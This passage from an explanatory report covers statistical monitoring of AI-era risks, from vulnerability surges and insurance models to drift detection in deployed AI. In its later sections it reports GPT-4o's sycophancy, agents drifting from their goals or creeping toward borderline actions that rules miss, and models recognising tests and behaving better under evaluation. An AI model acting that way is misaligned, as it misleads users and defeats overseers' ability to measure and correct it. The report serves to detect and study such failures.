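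The marks give only a lower limit for AI's share, since researchers don't have to say how they found a flaw. Only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's entries carry one, yet the company told customers to expect more flaws as AI helps to find them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching drives most of the increase, although VulnCheck traces just 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5 percent, to Anthropic. The timing supports his view. Using figures from Talos, Cisco's security research group, Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. A larger budget for ordinary searching could also explain some of the increase, a possibility METR mentions.

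DefectDojo adds a third cause, which is that programmers using AI write more code and so create more flaws. This one would mean software has become less safe. But Talos says AI is mostly finding familiar kinds of flaw in code that is often decades old.

Whether the new rate lasts depends on which cause dominates. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, and Talos expects discoveries to peak once AI has worked through them. It compares this pattern to that of "format string" flaws, which researchers first recognised in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws rose until 2005 and then fell. DefectDojo calls the present rate the new normal, citing cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, who has said that each round of AI scanning turns up new bugs. DefectDojo has a commercial interest in that view because it sells AI-based code analysis. Stenberg's observation still matters, because if better models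 keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, the backlog contains more flaws than any single model can find.

### More flaws found, or more danger

A flaw is dangerous mainly if attackers use it. The US cyber agency, CISA, lists flaws with evidence of real attacks, and VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Both lists have grown much more slowly than the catalogue. VulnCheck's list gained 10 percent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while new catalogue entries rose by 45 percent. Talos later found year-on-year increases of 37 percent for CISA's list and 105 percent for the catalogue. Of Microsoft's 1,415 flaws in October, Talos knew of one that attackers had used.

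According to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), the share of flaws rated "critical" has roughly halved, so a doubling of the total would leave the number of critical flaws about the same. At cURL, though, the number of flaws above the lowest severity level rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

Lists of flaws known to have been attacked measure danger better than the catalogue does, but flaws are added to them late. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found a median delay of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known attack on it. The catalogue was growing by about 16 percent a month, or nearly half in 80 days. So even if attackers used a constant share of new flaws, the list of attacked flaws would appear to lag well behind. This could explain a good part of the gap that Talos found, and flaws from the autumn may still be added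 to the list.

VulnCheck's figures are also easy to misread. Cornelißen reports that the exploited share of flaws has stayed at about 1.4 percent. At a constant share, doubling the total would also double the number of exploited flaws, which doesn't fit increases of 10 or 37 percent. The figures cover different lists and periods, and the share depends on whether one dates flaws by publication or first attack. Zero Day Clock (2026), a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by published flaws, partly because more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises only the published count.

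The speed of attacks is a more worrying sign. VulnCheck's median delay fell by a third, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from the vendor's patch. However, some of the fall in the delay may come from the increase in new flaws. When their number doubles, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is recent, which lowers the typical age of the ones they use.

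Estimates of the delay between disclosure and exploitation differ widely. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That puts its median below seven days, while VulnCheck's is 80, so the two firms must be measuring different things. A trend can therefore be inferred only from changes within one firm's series.

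A rise in exploited flaws should at least be quick to detect. CISA added an average of 18.9 flaws a month to its list over three years. If additions are independent, the standard deviation is about √18.9, or 4.3, so a rise of 37 percent is a shift of 1.6 standard deviations, which CUSUM would detect in four or five months. CISA added 30 flaws in August 2026, the most in a long while but fewer than the 32 it added in March 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. However, the list counts distinct flaws, and attackers often use one flaw against thousands of organisations, so the number of victims could double without any additions to the list.

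### Rules for what to repair first

Many organisations used to fix flaws in order of severity score. This approach depends on a high score being a reasonable guide to danger and on a team being able to fix every flaw above a certain score. When the number of flaws doubles, the team can no longer fix them all.

CISA revised its rules on 10 June. Its new directive for US government agencies sets the deadline for each flaw based on four factors: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The deadline is three days in the worst case. Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* that CISA also stopped its weekly bulletin of new flaws in September.

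Exploit-prediction scores are a statistical version of the same idea. The best known, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The model is trained on past attacks, using features of each flaw such as the vendor and whether attack code has been published, so its estimates depend on attackers still choosing flaws in much the same way. FIRST, which manages EPSS, released the fourth version in March 2025, more than a year before the surge.

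Gamblin used EPSS to argue that the surge adds little danger. Of the 7,773 entries that his model projected for GitHub from May to December, only 47 would be on CISA's list or have an EPSS score above 10 percent. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) likewise reports that this dangerous subset has stayed largely flat. But an EPSS score is a forecast. If AI makes it easier to attack flaws that attackers used to ignore, a model trained on older attacks will give those flaws low scores, which will make the subset look flat. CISA's list is better evidence here, although flaws appear on it later.

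An advantage of EPSS is that users can test it within weeks. If 10,000 flaws have an average score of 0.5 percent, about 50 of them should come under attack in the next 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 7. Seventy-five attacked flaws would be a standardised error of more than +3. But the test can miss attacks, because sensors recognise an attack only if someone has written a signature for it, and APNIC describes writing reliable signatures as a growing bottleneck. Attacks on new flaws could therefore go unrecorded, and scores that are too low would look accurate.

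### Insurers' loss models

An insurer's basic estimate of its losses is the expected number of claims times the average cost of a claim, plus an allowance for disasters that hit many customers at once. Because the estimate relies on past claims, it assumes that attackers will continue to succeed about as often against companies of a given size and type, and that the same answers on the application form will continue to indicate the same level of risk.

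The form often asks how quickly a company repairs critical flaws. Hinton points out that Microsoft's October release alone contained 85 of them, which makes a promise to repair every one on time much harder to keep. A company that answers "within 30 days" in both 2024 and 2026 is promising to do much more work in 2026. The insurer's model would treat the two answers as equal, although the company may be more likely in 2026 to fall behind on the one flaw that attackers use. Some insurers have started to watch for such flaws themselves. Coalition, for example, alerts its customers when attackers are using a newly discovered one.

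How soon an insurer would notice that its model has failed depends on the type of loss. Suppose it has 10,000 customers and expects 2 percent of them to claim each year. It then expects 200 claims, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a 20 percent rise would produce a standardised error of +2.8 after one year. An insurer with 500 customers expects ten claims, and a 20 percent rise adds only two, well within normal variation. Claims also arrive late, because victims may take months to discover an attack and longer to settle the costs. Claims from customers who use the same software are correlated.

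Forecasts of disasters are far harder to test. Suppose an event that used to have a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year now has a 1 in 10 chance. Five years without one would be only about 1.5 times as probable under the old rate as under the new one. The ratio would reach 19, the threshold in Wald's test with 5 percent error rates, only after 35 years without a disaster. A single disaster would multiply the odds in favour of the new rate by five, but by then the insurer would already have suffered the loss it was trying to estimate. Insurers can't check the model against outcomes for such events in any useful time, so they have to rely on judgement about how AI changes the attack.

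### Models of AI misuse

Quantitative models of AI misuse typically break an attack into steps. A simple model multiplies the number of groups willing to attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average damage. The modeller then estimates how much AI raises each factor. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by 50%, the expected damage rises by a factor of 2.25.

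The errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two, independently of the others, their product is typically wrong by a factor of four. The estimates may also be wrong in the same direction, because several depend on how capable AI models will be, which many forecasts have underestimated.

Such a model usually holds some factors constant, such as the number of willing attackers and the quality of defence, because nobody has data on how AI changes them. Easier tools could attract people who lacked the skills to attack before. Defence has both improved and worsened in 2026, because the tools that find flaws also help to repair them, but the people who check the reports have more work than they can handle. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding in July that attackers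 had used only about 1 percent of the flaws discovered with AI. One of VulnCheck's researchers concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. A model that treats this mid-2026 balance as permanent could be out of date before its owners have a year of losses to compare it with.

For common crimes, the owners can compare total predicted damage with reported damage, but the individual factors may be wrong even when the totals match. An estimate with twice the true number of attempts and half the true success rate gives the correct total, then fails when AI changes only one of them. Victims often don't know whether an attacker used AI, so even a large error may not reveal which factor to correct. The early steps are easier to check because records of how many flaws attackers use, and how soon, are available within months, while a catastrophic attack may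 never happen while the model is in use.

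## Monitoring the behaviour of deployed AI systems

A popular AI system produces thousands of outcomes a day, whereas an insurer may wait decades for the catastrophic loss that would test its model. The company that runs the AI system can count how often it refuses a request, fails at a task or does something that a safety filter flags. The forecast is the rate measured in testing before release, and the forecast error is the rate in use minus that rate. For refusals, errors in both directions matter, because more refusals make the system less useful and fewer may mean that its safeguards have weakened.

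A run of positive errors can come from the AI model itself, but *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists changes in what people ask, who the users are, which documents the system looks up and how attackers try to misuse it. Or the tests may have underestimated the rate from the start.

### A flag rate that doubles

Suppose a filter flagged 1 percent of interactions in testing. In a batch of 1,000, we would then expect 10 flags with a standard deviation of 3.1, so 20 flags would be a standardised error of +3.2. Tests that count signs assume an even chance of a positive error, which is a problem for small batches. In a batch of 100, we expect one flag, and the chance of two or more is only 26 percent.

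CUSUM doesn't need batches. In a chart designed for a doubling to 2 percent, a flagged interaction adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because it is twice as probable at the new rate. An unflagged one subtracts 0.0102. Once the rate has doubled, the average gain per interaction is

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.0039

Wald's test with 5 percent error rates then needs roughly 750 interactions, if it happens to start at the moment of the change. The table gives the approximate average delay, in interactions, of a CUSUM chart designed for each new rate.

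| Flag rate after the change | False alarm once in 100,000 | False alarm once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 11,000 | 34,000 |
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 170 | 280 |

A service with 10,000 interactions a day would get a false alarm every ten days with the first setting, so it needs the second, which would still detect a doubling in about six hours. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that more harmful changes are detected sooner.

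These figures assume that the baseline is exact. A rate of 1 percent estimated from 1,000 test interactions has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the true rate was 1.3 percent all along, the first setting gives a false alarm about every 10,000 interactions instead of every 100,000. The figures also assume that interactions are independent, but messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other. If every conversation has ten messages with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the delay grows from 2,400 interactions to about 8,900.

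### Harmful and harmless changes

Users often change their habits, and most of these changes do no harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore proposes raising an alarm only when performance worsens by more than a chosen tolerance. The analyst uses labelled test data to calculate an upper limit for the original error rate. After deployment, the analyst keeps updating a lower limit for the current error rate, which stays valid however often it is checked. The analyst raises the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

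In their simulations, a baseline of 1,000 labelled examples left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the error rate therefore has to rise by about 7.5 points before an alarm is likely. They also trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Only digits moved to one side consistently set off the alarm, although these arguably look the least distorted to a person, so it would have been hard to guess from the images which change was harmful.

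When conditions keep changing, their guarantee covers the average error rate since the start of monitoring, so late changes are slow to detect. If the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent after 10,000 interactions, the average reaches 1.5 percent only after another 10,000. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this delay, but false alarms then continue at a steady rate, as with CUSUM.

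Suppose a hospital uses AI to predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and its patients become younger on average. A conformal test that compares new cases with old ones may raise an alarm, even though the predictions for young adults are as good as ever. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two monitors. One tracks only the inputs, such as age. When it detects a shift, the other gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new patients and checks whether the errors for the new patients are unusual compared with the errors in those cases.

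| Inputs | Errors, after reweighting | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | As expected | Mild shift, no alarm |
| Changed | Unusual | Shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Unchanged | Unusual | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |

The last row is a regime change in the strict sense, such as a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

In an experiment with US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 cases. The ordinary conformal test gave unnecessary alarms and WATCH avoided them. For harmful changes in three data sets, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 537 to 803. Both had to keep the chance of ever giving a false alarm below 1 percent. Most of this advantage disappears if the methods may give a false alarm every 20,000 cases. The delays are then 102 to 156 cases for WATCH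 and 111 to 193 for the other method, and on data about bicycle rentals the two are equally fast. (The team later corrected a theorem that lacked a necessary assumption, but the assumption holds in the setting they tested.)

WATCH can also fail to raise an alarm when performance gets worse. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 percent of easy cases and 30 percent of hard ones, and the share of hard cases rises from 10 to 50 percent. The overall error rate then rises from 7.5 to 17.5 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method would raise an alarm, but WATCH may not, because the model does no worse on hard cases than before. A hospital deciding whether to keep using the model probably needs that alarm, even if an engineer may not.

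### When the right answers come late

Both methods require knowing whether the AI system was right. A bank may not learn for years whether a borrower repays, and a company may have people check only a small sample of a chatbot's answers. If reviewers check 100 random interactions a day and their results arrive two weeks later, collecting 2,400 interactions takes 24 days and the alarm comes after 38 days. An automatic flag applied to all 10,000 daily interactions would cover 2,400 in about six hours.

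Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still works when labels arrive late and in batches, but the first labels to arrive may be unrepresentative. If customers report failures within a day and confirm successes only after a month, the latest week will always look bad. The analyst should compare it with how earlier weeks looked when they were equally recent.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, avoid the need for new labels by training a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs alone. They use old labelled data to choose a threshold above which the predicted error usually means a large real one. During use, they track how many inputs have a predicted error above this threshold.

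The method can work even when the second model predicts errors poorly. In experiments on four data sets, the second model explained less than 30 percent of the variation in errors, but the method still detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Simply tracking the average predicted error detected 67 percent, with 41 percent false alarms. The method did less well on natural shifts in US census data, where models trained on one state in 2014 made predictions for other states and later years. It detected 48 percent of those harmful shifts, though only about 2 percent of its alarms were false.

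The guarantee against false alarms holds only if inputs wrongly marked as high-error don't become more common. A more serious limitation is that the second model receives only the inputs, so the method can't detect a change that affects only the correct answers. If a tax law changes, for example, a chatbot's old answers to the same questions become wrong, but the questions and the predicted errors stay the same.

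A few true labels help with this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one of several methods that combine them with many easily obtained predictions. The analyst averages the predictions over all interactions, then corrects that average by the average gap between prediction and truth in the labelled ones. If predictions and labels have a correlation of 0.8, the gap has 36 percent of the variance of the labels, so about a third as many labels give the same precision. The reduction is smaller if a change makes the predictions worse.

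### Agents that drift during a long task

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence goes wrong. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tests a monitor that follows the whole sequence and looks for drift in the agent's role, goal or use of evidence. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of flags that are correct, was above 93 percent on every benchmark when it used either of the two larger language models tested. The monitor left at least 95.8 percent of normal runs unflagged.

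Drift is probably rarer in practice than in a benchmark. If one run in 100 drifts and the monitor wrongly flags 4.2 percent of normal runs, about four in five flags are false, even if the monitor catches every drifting run. The flag rate can still reveal a change in how often runs drift. If the share of drifting runs doubles to 2 percent, the flag rate rises from 5.2 to 6.1 percent, but detecting that rise takes over four times as many runs as it would with a monitor that is never wrong.

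Rules that forbid certain actions don't catch an agent that gradually takes more of the borderline actions the rules allow. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated this with a simple program in place of a language model. Over 200 steps, the share of borderline tools among the program's choices rose from 20 to 75 percent. The program never used a forbidden tool, so the enforcement system never reacted. A monitor that compared the program's behaviour with its earlier behaviour raised an alarm after about 126 steps, when the share had reached roughly 55 percent. A real agent's behaviour would be noisier, which would probably lengthen the delay.

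*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of the field, lists three common sources of drift in agents: their memory and the documents they retrieve, changes to their tools, and changes in their environment or workload. According to the review, it is an open question which monitors can detect drift early enough to stop an agent before small deviations add up to harm.

### Two post-mortems

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the standard evaluations looked good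 and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

A CUSUM designed to detect bad user ratings would probably not have raised an alarm, because the numbers had moved in what looked like the right direction. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so flattery could improve both the training score and the test result.

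The testers' doubts look important in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how strong this evidence was at the time. Asking users more questions before a full release would have been an easy way to check whether the testers' doubts were justified.

Later that year, Anthropic took much longer to find a problem with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug began sending 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server on 5 August. Users complained in early August, but it was hard to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first bug much worse. At its peak two days later, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

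Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, and deployed a fix for that bug on 4 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September the company found that one of the bugs also affected another model. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

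A calculation with invented failure rates shows how hard the first bug was to see in overall figures. Suppose the wrong server raises the failure rate on some task from 10 to 20 percent. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall failure rate rises to 10.08 percent, and Wald's test with 5 percent error rates needs about 750,000 requests to detect this. With 16 percent affected, the overall rate is 11.6 percent and about 2,000 requests are enough. If engineers test each type of server separately, they need only about 65 requests to the faulty one. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, which should help if it separates the results by server.

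### Models that change without notice

Customers who build products on a company's AI model can also check for themselves whether it has changed. One reason to check is that a provider can save money by quietly substituting a smaller or compressed model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. The model's behaviour can also change without the provider intending it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates.

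One method looks for prompts where a model's two most probable first words are almost tied. At the least random setting, the model normally gives the same first word every time, but when two words are almost tied, it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. To find such prompts, the analyst sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. After recording 50 answers to each of these, the analyst needs only three new answers to each of five prompts per check.

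Chauvin and colleagues tested this on nine open models that they had slightly altered. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only the models' answers scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

They then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider Together AI had publicly announced one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The causes of the others are less certain, since changes in hardware or software can also break ties. If all eight were real, a service like these changes about once every three to five months. Someone monitoring a product built on such a service could use this rate as a prior.

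Newer tests are designed to ignore harmless differences. Honest providers run the same model in many slightly different ways, so *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its test on a range of legitimate set-ups. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services, and it needed a few hundred requests to detect a provider that replaced the model in 10 percent of requests.

When models change this often, the baseline soon goes out of date. Rombouts and Wilms (2024), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams*, faced this problem with forecasts of delivery demand in London. They set a new baseline whenever they detected a change in forecasting performance, and their forecasts were more accurate than with a standard change-point test. But frequent resets can hide a slow deterioration. If each of seven updates raises the flag rate by a tenth, the rate nearly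 doubles without a large change at any single update. Keeping the original baseline as well as the latest one makes the total increase visible.

### Many monitors at once

A company may monitor its system separately for each product, language and type of failure. If 100 independent monitors each record eight errors and none is biased, an average of about 0.8 monitors will have all eight errors in the same direction, and there is a 54 percent chance that at least one will. An analyst who notices such a run in one monitor and calculates its probability as 1/128 is ignoring the other 99 monitors.

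The simplest correction for running 100 monitors instead of one is to make each threshold 100 times stricter. An e-process tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets on a change, so the analyst raises an alarm when that wealth reaches 2,000 dollars instead of 20. In the example of the doubled flag rate, if the betting starts at the change, the delay rises from about 830 interactions to about 2,000, which is only 2.4 times as long.

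A single combined monitor is usually worse than separate ones. Suppose the flag rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent in one of 30 equally common topics. The overall rate rises only to 1.03 percent, and a single monitor needs more than 500,000 interactions to detect the change. Thirty separate monitors with stricter thresholds need about 50,000 in total. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same in an experiment with scores for a chatbot's answers. When quality dropped on one criterion in one topic, separate monitors detected the drop, but a monitor that combined the topics never did, even with the same number of expensive checks.

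To detect a change that affects many topics a little, the analyst can divide one dollar equally among 100 gamblers and raise an alarm when their combined wealth reaches 20 dollars. This happens if one gambler multiplies its cent by 2,000, or if ten multiply theirs by 200. The guarantee holds even if the gamblers' results are correlated. But when the wealth comes from many gamblers, the alarm shows only that something has changed, and the analyst still has to find out which topics were affected.

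### When the test changes its meaning

Companies increasingly use one language model, the judge, to score another's answers. If the scores fall, the answers may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li distinguishes the two cases using 200 older answers that people have already scored. After every fifth new answer, the current judge rescores one of these. The older answers and their human scores never change, so any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

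Li tested this by replacing the judge, a Gemini model, with a newer version that gave slightly higher scores. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one data set, typically after about 500 answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on another. Li also gave the original judge stricter instructions, which made an unchanged product look worse. When the method waited up to 300 answers before attributing a change in scores to the product, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first data set and in all 120 on the second.

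Li's method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product if the repeated checks are too infrequent. With only 50 human-scored answers and a check after every twentieth new answer, it did so in 98 of the 120 runs in which the judge had changed. Ordinary repeated significance tests gave false alarms in 75 percent of runs without any change. Li's method also depends on the human scores remaining a good standard, so people have to renew them occasionally.

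A harder problem is that AI models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. For *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR research note, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

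Test results can then improve while behaviour in use stays the same. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 2 percent of all other cases. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, the measured rate is 1.6 percent. If a later model behaves the same way but recognises 60 percent of the tests, the measured rate halves to 0.8 percent. Scoring the same test again doesn't reveal this, because the test hasn't changed.

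A dishonest API provider can cause a similar problem if it detects an audit and responds with a better model than the one it usually serves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. More realistic tests should also be harder for AI models to detect, though a more capable model may need fewer clues to recognise a test.

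A company can also take its baseline from the first weeks of real use. If the flag rate was 1 percent in tests that the system could recognise as tests and is now 2 percent, the company can use that early data to tell whether the rate has risen since release or was 2 percent all along.
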